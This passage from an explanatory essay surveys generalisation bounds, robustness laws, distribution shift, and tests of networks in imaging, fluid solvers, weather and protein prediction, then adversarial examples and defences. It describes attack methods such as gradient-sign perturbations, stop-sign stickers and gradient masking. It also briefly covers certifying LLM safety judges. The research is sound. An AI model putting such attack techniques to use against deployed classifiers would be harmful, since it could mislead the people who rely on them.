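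This bound can distinguish real labels from random ones. A file that reproduces n coin-flip labels needs about n bits, which makes the margin at least 59 points, more than the 50% error of guessing. A network trained on real labels can be compressed much further. Wilson cites an error bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Guessing on CIFAR-10 is wrong 90% of the time.

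The guarantee only partly explains why networks generalise, because an engineer finds out whether a network is compressible only after training it. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to language models in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, and acknowledge that they have not explained why the models are so simple.

### How tight the newest bounds are

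Many bounds of this kind apply to a compressed or randomised version of a network rather than the one people use. Bazinet and colleagues avoid this by training a second, simpler network that has a good bound. They then count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled pictures, and add a limit on that disagreement to the simpler network's bound. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a measured error of 5.84%, the resulting bound ranges from 17% to 82%, depending on how they build the simpler network. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gives a 22-digit percentage.

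The best of these results, 17%, comes from testing the simpler network on examples held out from its training. An ordinary test of the original classifier on 10,000 fresh pictures would give a tighter bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error would be below about 7.4% with the same 99% confidence. The newer bounds are mainly useful for explaining generalisation, or for giving some guarantee when labelled data are too scarce to hold any back.

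For language models, the usual error measure is the loss per token, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Finzi and colleagues studied models trained with the most efficient split of computing power between model size and data, which is about 20 tokens per weight. In their worked example, each weight is stored in 3 bits and the training loss is about 2 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The bound on the loss for new tokens is about 1.8 nats higher. The training loss is roughly equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the bound to choosing among about 45, out of a vocabulary of 50,000.

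*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the error of two other models on unseen data by counting the internal features they use. These bounds are looser, and the one for GPT-2 Small becomes vacuous with 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000.

| System | Measured | Guaranteed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, Bazinet and colleagues | 5.84% error | at most 17.4% | 90% |
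| Worked example, Finzi and colleagues | about 2 nats | at most about 3.8 | about 11 |
| Gemma-2B, *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | 6.43 bits | at most 13.60 | 17.97 |
| GPT-2 Small, *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | 7.37 bits | at most 14.84 | 15.62 |

A better compression method tightens the guarantee. In Qiu, Finzi and colleagues' *Requential Coding* (2026), a "student" model generates candidate training texts and a stronger "teacher" picks among them. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the compressed file needs to record only the picks, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. The method compresses models to about 1 bit per weight. In the formula from Finzi and colleagues, that would reduce the added 1.8 nats to about 0.7, not counting any amount by which the student performs worse than its teacher. Qiu and colleagues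 report the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights, and find that the bounds tighten as models and data grow together, which counts against the idea that larger networks must generalise worse.

The analysis by Finzi and colleagues covers only the next token, given a context from the training text. It does not cover whole answers or whether they are true.

Two newer studies bound task performance instead. They treat the base model as fixed and count only the bits needed to describe the later fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and transferred what it had learned into a tiny update to the base model. The guaranteed accuracy is 6–11% below the measured accuracy and 9–51% above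 the base model's. The update keeps 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, whose bound is vacuous.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) does the same for judges, models that check whether another model's answers are safe. Sharing one scaling factor across all layers cuts the description of one update from 576 bits to 80. If a judge made no mistakes on 1,000 training examples, the paper's formula would limit its true error to about 34% with 576 bits and about 7% with 80. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.3% from 1,000 failure-free test cases, but those cases could not be used for training.

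These guarantees also require the base model to be independent of the examples, which is hard to check. Zhu and colleagues used general-knowledge data that include MMLU and ARC, public question sets released years before the base model, so the model may have learned from them. Lamb and colleagues add that the monitored model, its instructions and the mix of prompts must stay the same after certification. If any of these changes, the guarantee must be recomputed.

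### Why a smooth fit needs more weights

A network can generalise well on average and still change its answer abruptly between similar inputs. The Lipschitz constant measures this: it is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate it to the number of weights p, the number of training examples n and the number of input dimensions d. If a network fits noisy data more closely than the noise level, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

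$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n weights are normally enough to fit n examples. But with p = n and d = 1,000, the constant is at least about 32. Lowering it to about 1 takes nd weights, a thousand times as many.

The proof depends on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Such a function is very unlikely to match labels that are randomly +1 or −1. A single function with Lipschitz constant L matches all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can compute roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to be likely to fit. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the proof needs isoperimetry because Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a weaker limit for smooth functions in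 high dimensions. The law also assumes that the weights are not extremely large.

This can be read as a case for larger networks. If small networks cannot be both smooth and accurate on noisy data, their fragility may come from their size rather than from deep learning itself. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that smooth, accurate networks for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion weights. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative, mainly because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and nobody knows how many fewer. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the same reasoning gives 1 to 10 million weights. An earlier experiment found that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3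 million.

Under the law, a network must be large to achieve a smooth fit of this kind, but a large network can still be jagged. Even a smooth network can be wrong between its training examples. An engineer can avoid the size requirement by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

### What changes with a new source of data

Smoothness limits the effect of small changes to an input. Inputs from another hospital, camera or website may differ by much more, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that robustness guarantees can rest on assumptions that do not match such natural shifts. The standard result for this situation comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010. Let S be the old source, T the new one, and H the set of yes-or-no classifiers under consideration. For every classifier h in H,

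$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side is the error on the new source. The term ε_S(h) on the right is the error on the old source, which an ordinary test set estimates.

The divergence, ½d, measures how much the two sources differ, using pairs of classifiers in H. Each pair disagrees at some rate on each source, and the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. Estimating it requires inputs from both sources but no labels, because it compares classifiers with each other rather than with the correct labels.

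Marcus's experiment with even and odd numbers is an extreme case. For the last binary digit of the answer, the rules "copy the last digit" and "always answer 0" agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one. The divergence is therefore 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% on that digit, which is what Marcus observed. Convolution helped by removing such pairs of rules, since a network that treats every position alike cannot single out the last digit.

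The remaining term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one classifier in H can achieve on the two sources together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right]$$

λ is large when the right answers have changed, and it cannot be estimated without labels from the new source. Suppose a filter for banned messages has a 2% error rate, and the website then changes its rules so that 10% of messages need the opposite decision. The messages themselves are the same, so the divergence is zero. But any classifier that gives one answer per message must be wrong about that 10% under either the old rules or the new ones, so λ is at least 0.1, and the filter's error may rise to 12%. If the rules had stayed the same, the unlabelled messages would have been identical, but λ could have been zero.

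A small number of labelled examples from a new source is enough to show how well a model performs there. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a model chosen without using those examples, the penalty for file size disappears and only a margin like Hoeffding's remains, which is about 4 points with 1,000 labelled cases. Someone has to collect and label cases for each new source, because results from one source don't guarantee performance on the next. Zhu and colleagues don't cover settings that keep changing, such as live online tools.

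## Tests in scientific computing, where the right answer is known

In scientific computing, an equation or a measurement supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label test cases by hand. The network takes over a calculation, such as turning a scanner's readings into an image or working out how a fluid will flow. Most of these calculations also have a classical method, built on physics or mathematics, that researchers can run on the same inputs. If only the network fails, the fault lies in the network or its training, but if both methods fail, the problem itself may be too hard.

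### Small changes to a medical scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is an example of the image-recovery task that Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied theoretically. The scanner's readings are weighted sums over the whole image, written y = Ax, where x is the image and A describes the scanner. Many images fit the readings from a shortened scan. Compressed sensing finds the simplest of these, whereas a network produces one that resembles the scans it was trained on.

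Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays. For a network f, their program started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to find a change r to the image for which

$$\|f(A(x+r)) - f(Ax)\| \text{ is large while } \|r\| \text{ is small.}$$

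They also added small details to the images, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", to see whether the networks would reproduce them. In a third test, they changed the number of readings. A dash in the table means the paper's main text describes no result.

| Network | Tiny change | Small added detail | More readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | severe false features | kept | quality rises |
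| AUTOMAP (MRI) | severe distortion | kept | cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | severe false features | partly blurred | quality levels off |
| Med 50 (CT) | moderately unstable | – | quality falls |
| Ell 50 (CT) | – | lost | quality falls steeply |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | badly blurred | quality falls |

Compressed sensing handled the same tiny changes, so the problem was not too hard. The smallest change to the Deep MRI input was invisible to the eye but produced false features that looked like anatomy, whereas the largest produced an image that any doctor would reject.

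Networks do not always break down on unfamiliar details. Deep MRI was trained on heart scans without letters or symbols, yet it reproduced them clearly when they were added. Antun and colleagues also warn that their program looks for the worst case, and that the failures it finds may be rare in practice. Establishing how rare would require large statistical tests of each network.

### The same search applied to the classical method

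Antun and colleagues searched for changes that harm networks, but not for ones that harm compressed sensing. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) searched for both. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that prefers images with few changes in brightness and has proven error bounds. For each method and each noise level, they searched for the noise that caused the largest error. The tasks ranged from artificial signals to real knee scans.

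In every task, the networks were at least as robust as the classical method, and they were more accurate under medium and high levels of random noise. In one task, the worst noise found by the search made the networks draw ellipses that were not in the original image, but the classical method drew them too when given the same readings. The search had in effect added ellipses to the data, so any method that relied on the data would have shown them.

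Genzel and colleagues trace much of the earlier instability to training on noise-free readings. In one experiment, a network trained this way broke down at about 15% worst-case noise, while the same design trained with random noise did not. Noise-free training cannot explain every failure, because Antun and colleagues describe AUTOMAP's training data as including noise. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) partly reconciles these findings: networks often cannot reach very high accuracy with even a little noise, but they can be robust when the noise is larger.

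The two teams also measured different things. Genzel and colleagues mainly report the relative error over the whole image, which is a kind of average. If a spot 5 pixels square, about as bright as the rest of the image, vanished from a scan of 320 by 320 pixels, that error would be only

$$\sqrt{25/102{,}400} \approx 1.6\%$$

A doctor looking for a small tumour would care more about the spot. Genzel and colleagues show that a network can be stable, but they do not claim that every network is.

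### Correcting a network with the scanner's own data

*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) builds a correcting loop, called ACID, around some of the unstable networks. The network produces an image, and a compressed-sensing step simplifies it. The program then calculates the readings the scanner would have recorded from that image and subtracts them from the real ones to get a residual. The network turns the residual into a correction, which the program adds to the image. The cycle repeats 100 times for CT and 300 times for MRI.

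The loop can work with an inaccurate network, as long as the network's estimates are closer to the true image than a blank image would be. If the network's error is always at most half the size of the image being recovered, each round halves the remaining error that can be detected from the readings, and ten rounds cut it to about a thousandth. Wu and colleagues assume that their networks meet this condition but do not prove it.

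With ACID, the added words became legible again in Ell 50 and DAGAN reconstructions, and quality rose with the number of readings. The images also held up when the attack targeted the whole loop instead of the network alone. But the tests cover only 23 cases, many of them variants of the same few pictures. Wu and colleagues tuned the two settings separately for different cases, and one ranges from 0.01 to 60. They apparently chose these values partly by comparing the results with the true image, which a hospital would not have.

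### How fast networks solve fluid equations

Engineers describe flowing air and water with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities change in space and time. Classical solvers can reach almost any accuracy given enough computing time, so the main reason to use a neural network is speed. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that compared networks with classical solvers on fluid problems, and the network outperformed the solver in 76 of them.

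They checked those 76 articles against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a classical solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. The classical solver must also be efficient for the problem. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger classical solvers, which beat the network in seven. In the most cited article, a reported speed-up of 1,000 times fell to 7 times. In the next most cited, a network reported to be 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower.

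The review also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. It compared the 76 articles with 60 on physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy the equation itself and are known to be far slower than classical solvers at this task. The speed comparison appeared in 80% of the first group's abstracts and 8% of the second's. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, but not proof, of biased reporting.

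These findings mean that published success rates in this field are a poor guide to how well the method works. They concern the researchers' comparisons more than the networks' answers, and a network that is slower than promised may still give trustworthy answers. The search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather, where the evidence for networks is much better.

### Weather forecasting, the strongest success

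A learned weather model takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts its state 6 or 12 hours later, then repeats the step to forecast ten days or more ahead. Its main training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical model.

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, FGN and GenCast, with the physical ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs daily. For the 41 tropical cyclones of 2025 that they could score, they measured how much probability each ensemble had assigned to where the storm went. FGN beat the physical ensemble on about 90%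 of the storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%. Both also had lower errors than the physical ensemble for the atmosphere as a whole, and their lead was larger near cyclones than elsewhere.

Both learned models underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% on average. The training data may be part of the cause, since ERA5 understates cyclone winds even more than the models do. In a separate test on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast's average score around cyclones was 3–5% better than that of another learned model, FourCastNet 3, for most of the forecast period, but GenCast underestimated peak winds more at short and medium range.

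### Storms removed from the training data

Ordinary scores do not show whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. To test this, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained the learned model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed from the training data every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 or above. This cut the data by a quarter, so they also trained a control on a set of the same size that kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

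The control forecast these storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, although Category 5 begins at about 970 in these data. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training set, this model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm and, as Sun and colleagues point out, gave no sign that the forecast was wrong. The model did about as well as the control on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so the usual scores would not have exposed the problem.

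This is the kind of test that the dispute over Marcus's "training space" called for, because the researchers fixed in advance how the new cases would differ from the old. It also shows that his 1998 definition, based on feature values that never occur in training, is too crude for weather, because the model's success depended on whether the training data contained storms that work in the same way. Pressures below 988 hectopascals did occur in the reduced data, in storms outside the tropics, but they did not help, probably because different physical processes drive those storms. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the Western Pacific only, the model forecast many Category 5 storms there with some success. The training data had no such low pressures at those locations, but it included the same kind of storm in other oceans.

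Sun and colleagues tested only one model because retraining is expensive, but they expect similar models to behave alike. Models can also perform poorly on behaviour that is present in the data but rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly.

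### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models without retraining them. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some location broke the record for that calendar month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid point and time separately. Of the three learned models, GraphCast and FuXi had lower average temperature errors than ECMWF's main physical model, and all three had lower average wind errors. But on record-breaking cases, the physical model was more accurate at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their forecasts could be.

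These models each give a single forecast, and training rewards a low average error. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 42°C next week and a 90% chance of 32°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

$$0.1 \times 42 + 0.9 \times 32 = 33$$

A model that follows this rule will never forecast the record, even if its probabilities are exactly right. A physical model simulates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C. An ensemble of 50 forecasts would ideally include about five above the record.

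Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) report in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that learned ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in all regions and at all forecast ranges they tested. *Beyond the record* (2026) finds the same for most variables and ranges. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) makes single forecasts from AI and physics-based models comparable before scoring them, and finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds all the models about equally informative and attributes their contrasting rankings largely to how each score penalises misses and false alarms.

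The replies seriously weaken the claim that learned models in general fail on records, but averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short range, where the outcome is least uncertain and averaging should matter least. They also got the same ranking when they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, a check against favouring models that predict too many extremes.

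The replies do not overturn the cyclone experiment either. A temperature that breaks the July record in one place may be ordinary in August or a few hundred kilometres away, whereas Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data worldwide. GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is consistent with this distinction because similar downpours had happened elsewhere. Physical models can supply the missing examples. KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe institute where Zhang works, lists adding simulated extremes to the training data as a possible remedy, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) describes a plan by Sun's team for a feedback loop between learned and physical models.

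### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which laboratories can measure, though slowly. Models can therefore be tested blind, by predicting structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. An early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure model, led the field with 25 of 43 test proteins, according to *Benchmarking AlphaFold3's protein-protein complex accuracy and machine learning prediction reliability* (2024). AlphaFold2 was far more accurate. The same paper argues that AlphaFold3, which also predicts how molecules fit together, needs independent validation before researchers rely on it for this.

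A model can score well on natural proteins without following the physics of folding, because evolution has produced many proteins that resemble one another. Deliberately altering a protein is a better test. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) used a search program to find small changes to the amino-acid sequence that would shift AlphaFold2's prediction as far as possible, and it found large shifts for some proteins from the blind contest CASP14. Small mutations often leave a protein's shape largely intact, so a large shift suggests that the prediction may be wrong. But the search only compared predictions with each other, and confirming an error would require determining the altered protein's shape in a laboratory.

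The opposite error is a prediction that stays the same when it should change. Researchers can test for this by altering the pocket where a drug attaches so that the drug no longer fits. A model that follows the physics should stop placing the drug there, while one that relies on resemblance to known examples may leave it where it was.

### Letting the network propose and an exact check decide

ACID is one example of a broader method, in which a network proposes an answer and an exact calculation tests it. This pays off when checking is much cheaper than solving. For a system of linear equations Au = b, the check takes one multiplication: put the proposed answer ũ into the equations and compute the residual, b − Aũ. The true error is then limited by

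$$\|u - \tilde{u}\| \le \frac{\|b - A\tilde{u}\|}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can scale the length of any vector. If σ is 0.1, a residual of 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 0.01, however the network arrived at its answer. The guarantee covers this particular input, which no test-set average can do.

Hybrid solvers check the network's output as part of the calculation. A classical solver that works by repeated correction can use a network to choose better corrections and stop only when the residual is small enough, so a bad suggestion slows the solver down without making the answer less accurate. Three of the 14 fair comparisons in McGreivy and Hakim's review report gains from this approach, either faster convergence or a better preconditioner, which is a transformation that makes the equations easier to solve.

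Formal proof applies the same idea to mathematics. A network writes a proof in a language that a computer can read, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules. The program cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so a person still has to read that statement.

When σ is zero, a small residual no longer shows that the image is accurate. This is always the case when a scanner takes fewer readings than the image has pixels. The knee scans that Genzel and colleagues used had 17,178 readings, each a pair of numbers, for 102,400 pixels, so at least 68,000 independent changes to the image would leave every reading unchanged. A false feature made up of such changes would not affect the residual, and only assumptions about what bodies look like can rule it out.

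There is no exact way to check a weather forecast before the event. Forecasters can run a physical model alongside the network for comparison, but that model has errors of its own and takes away much of the saving in time. They can later compare the forecast with what happened, which measures its accuracy but comes too late to help people in a storm's path. Each check of a protein prediction may require a long laboratory experiment. No equation can verify the name a network gives to an object in a photograph, and having a person check every picture would defeat the purpose of using a network.

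## Experiments with small, deliberate changes to the input

No exact check exists for photographs, but a tester can start with a picture that everyone agrees shows a dog and change it too slightly for anyone to notice. The right answer is still "dog", so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. Researchers call a picture deliberately altered like this an adversarial example. Marcus's claim about small changes rests mainly on such pictures.

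### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks. For a picture x that the network f classified correctly, they chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) = \text{the wrong label}$$

The result also had to be a valid image. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the researchers used an optimisation program to find an approximate answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces one result, a picture of a dog with a change people could not see, which the 2012 classifier AlexNet classified as an ostrich.

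Small random changes to a picture rarely fool a network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that adversarial pictures are rare among the pictures close to an ordinary one, which is why Szegedy and colleagues had to search for them. Yet a picture that fooled one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. This was puzzling, because errors caused by one network's random starting weights should not carry over to another. It also meant that an attacker might not need access to the target network.

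### Striped patterns, a road sign and a turtle

The school-bus example that Marcus cites comes from a 2014 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. Their program generated images without starting from photographs, by making random alterations and keeping those that raised a network's confidence in some label. The results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but AlexNet assigned familiar labels to the patterns with a median confidence of 88%. It labelled yellow and black stripes a school bus, although the picture had no wheels or windows. AlexNet had to pick one of 1,000 categories, but it could have spread its confidence across them. Adding such images to the training set as an extra category greatly reduced the photograph classifier's confidence in new ones, but it did not protect a classifier of handwritten digits.

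In both experiments, the researchers fed image files directly to the network. Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2017) instead put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see but looked like vandalism. The team had trained the network on 17 kinds of American road sign, used its weights to design the stickers, and cropped each frame to the sign, so they did not test a car's full vision system. Another group showed the altered signs to two standard object detectors, which locate objects in a whole scene, and both still detected stop signs. The first team responded in 2018 with new stickers that fooled a detector.

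Anish Athalye and colleagues (2017), who also used the classifier's weights, designed a surface pattern to make a toy turtle look like a rifle to the classifier from many angles. Their program simulated the turtle from random viewpoints, at random distances and in varied light, and adjusted the pattern to raise the average probability of the label "rifle". They then 3D-printed the turtle and took 100 photographs. The classifier, a standard ImageNet model, labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, made some other mistake in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It reliably recognised a turtle printed in the original pattern.

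### How many tiny changes add up

Early explanations blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse, that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a classifier's score is one such sum, over n input values. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative one by ε. If the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. For a colour photograph of 150,528 values and weights of average size 0.01, a shift of one brightness step (1/255) in each value moves the score by

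$$\tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a deliberate change to the input that raises the score by about 5.9 is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. Random shifts of the same size in the input values mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.01, they typically move the score by only about 0.015, or 388 times less. This explains why random noise seldom causes errors in a classifier that a deliberate change defeats easily.

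For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues used back-propagation to find how the training loss J depends on each input value, and shifted every value in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the right label and η for the change, which can be computed with one pass of backpropagation. When this method shifted pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, one network misread 89.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The shifts are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

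The same attack raised the error of logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, from 1.6% to 99% in telling 3s from 7s, so shallow models have this weakness too. Goodfellow and colleagues call criticism of deep networks on this point "somewhat misguided", because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists such changes. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem about unstable networks shows that representing such a function may require a larger network.

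The linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output between ordinary pictures and their adversarial versions and found that the path crossed many linear pieces, more than paths in random directions did. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear account, but it refutes only the claim that the network is exactly linear around a picture. The output can still be nearly linear across many short pieces if their slopes are similar, which is enough for the one-step attack.

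A more serious difficulty is that the scores of ordinary pictures also grow with the number of values. If the typical pictures of two classes differ by 0.1 per value in the direction that raises the score, their scores differ by about 150, and a shift of 5.9 hardly matters. Many dimensions and a linear score are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. The weights must also line up poorly with the real differences between the classes, so that the boundary is tilted and passes close to the pictures. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives roughly this rival account.

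### Useful features that people do not see

Training might produce such a boundary because the slant improves accuracy. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. They altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network classified it as a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the new training set was almost entirely mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

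The fresh network could not have learned this from the visible objects, because their labels were random, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and help predict the category. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, which are useful but so faint that a small change can reverse them. This also explains why an altered picture fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same features.

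The account does not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful when it was trained on them, so some adversarial examples simply exploit faults in one network.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) showed that relying on weak features can make a classifier more accurate but less robust. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each equal 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the opposite label makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses just the strong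 feature withstands this attack but is right only 95% of the time.

No cleverer classifier escapes this. If the strong feature is right with probability p, Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error of at most δ satisfies

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and an error of 1%, the limit is 19%. The result holds only if the strong feature is imperfect. In photographs, a dog's shape is a strong feature that people use with few mistakes, so the result does not prove that classifiers of photographs face an unavoidable trade-off.

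Too little data is another possible cause. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. In this setting, one example can be enough to classify new points accurately, but a classifier that also resists small changes needs about √d times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. This bound applies to every learning method, as Grohs and Voigtlaender's does, but real photographs do not form bell-shaped clouds.

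In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer account that starts from the kind of image Nguyen and colleagues bred. They changed random noise step by step until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given category. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural pictures of a category varied in only 10 to 20. The region that the network classifies as "cat" therefore fills so much of the space that any picture of a dog lies close to it. The result was much the same for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and a caption of random letters gave as large a region as a meaningful one.

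Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those that assigned smaller regions of images to each category were more robust, though even the most robust had regions far larger than the natural categories. This is a correlation, and it shows where the fooling images are more than it explains why training puts them there. Ilyas and colleagues answer that second question more directly.

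### Training against the attacker

The most successful defence, adversarial training, makes the attack part of the training. In place of the ordinary loss L, the training program minimises the loss after the worst allowed change δ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

The condition under "max" means that no single input value may change by more than ε. The inner step attacks the current network, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the attack's effect.

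Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their search was too slow to make this practical. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method to reduce the network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The retrained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it was wrong. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86–90%, as one would expect if random shifts mostly cancel out.

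A network trained against a one-step attack may still fail against one that takes several smaller steps. Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) therefore trained networks against a multi-step attack, keeping the total change within the permitted size after each step. With ten steps, the usual number on CIFAR-10, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. No practical attack can try every permitted change, so the method only estimates the highest loss such a change could cause, and it does not guarantee that the trained network will resist them all.

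### Why defences fail on retesting

Most attacks follow the slope, or gradient, of the loss. A defence can make that gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or rounding the input, without correcting the model's wrong answers on slightly changed pictures. The standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

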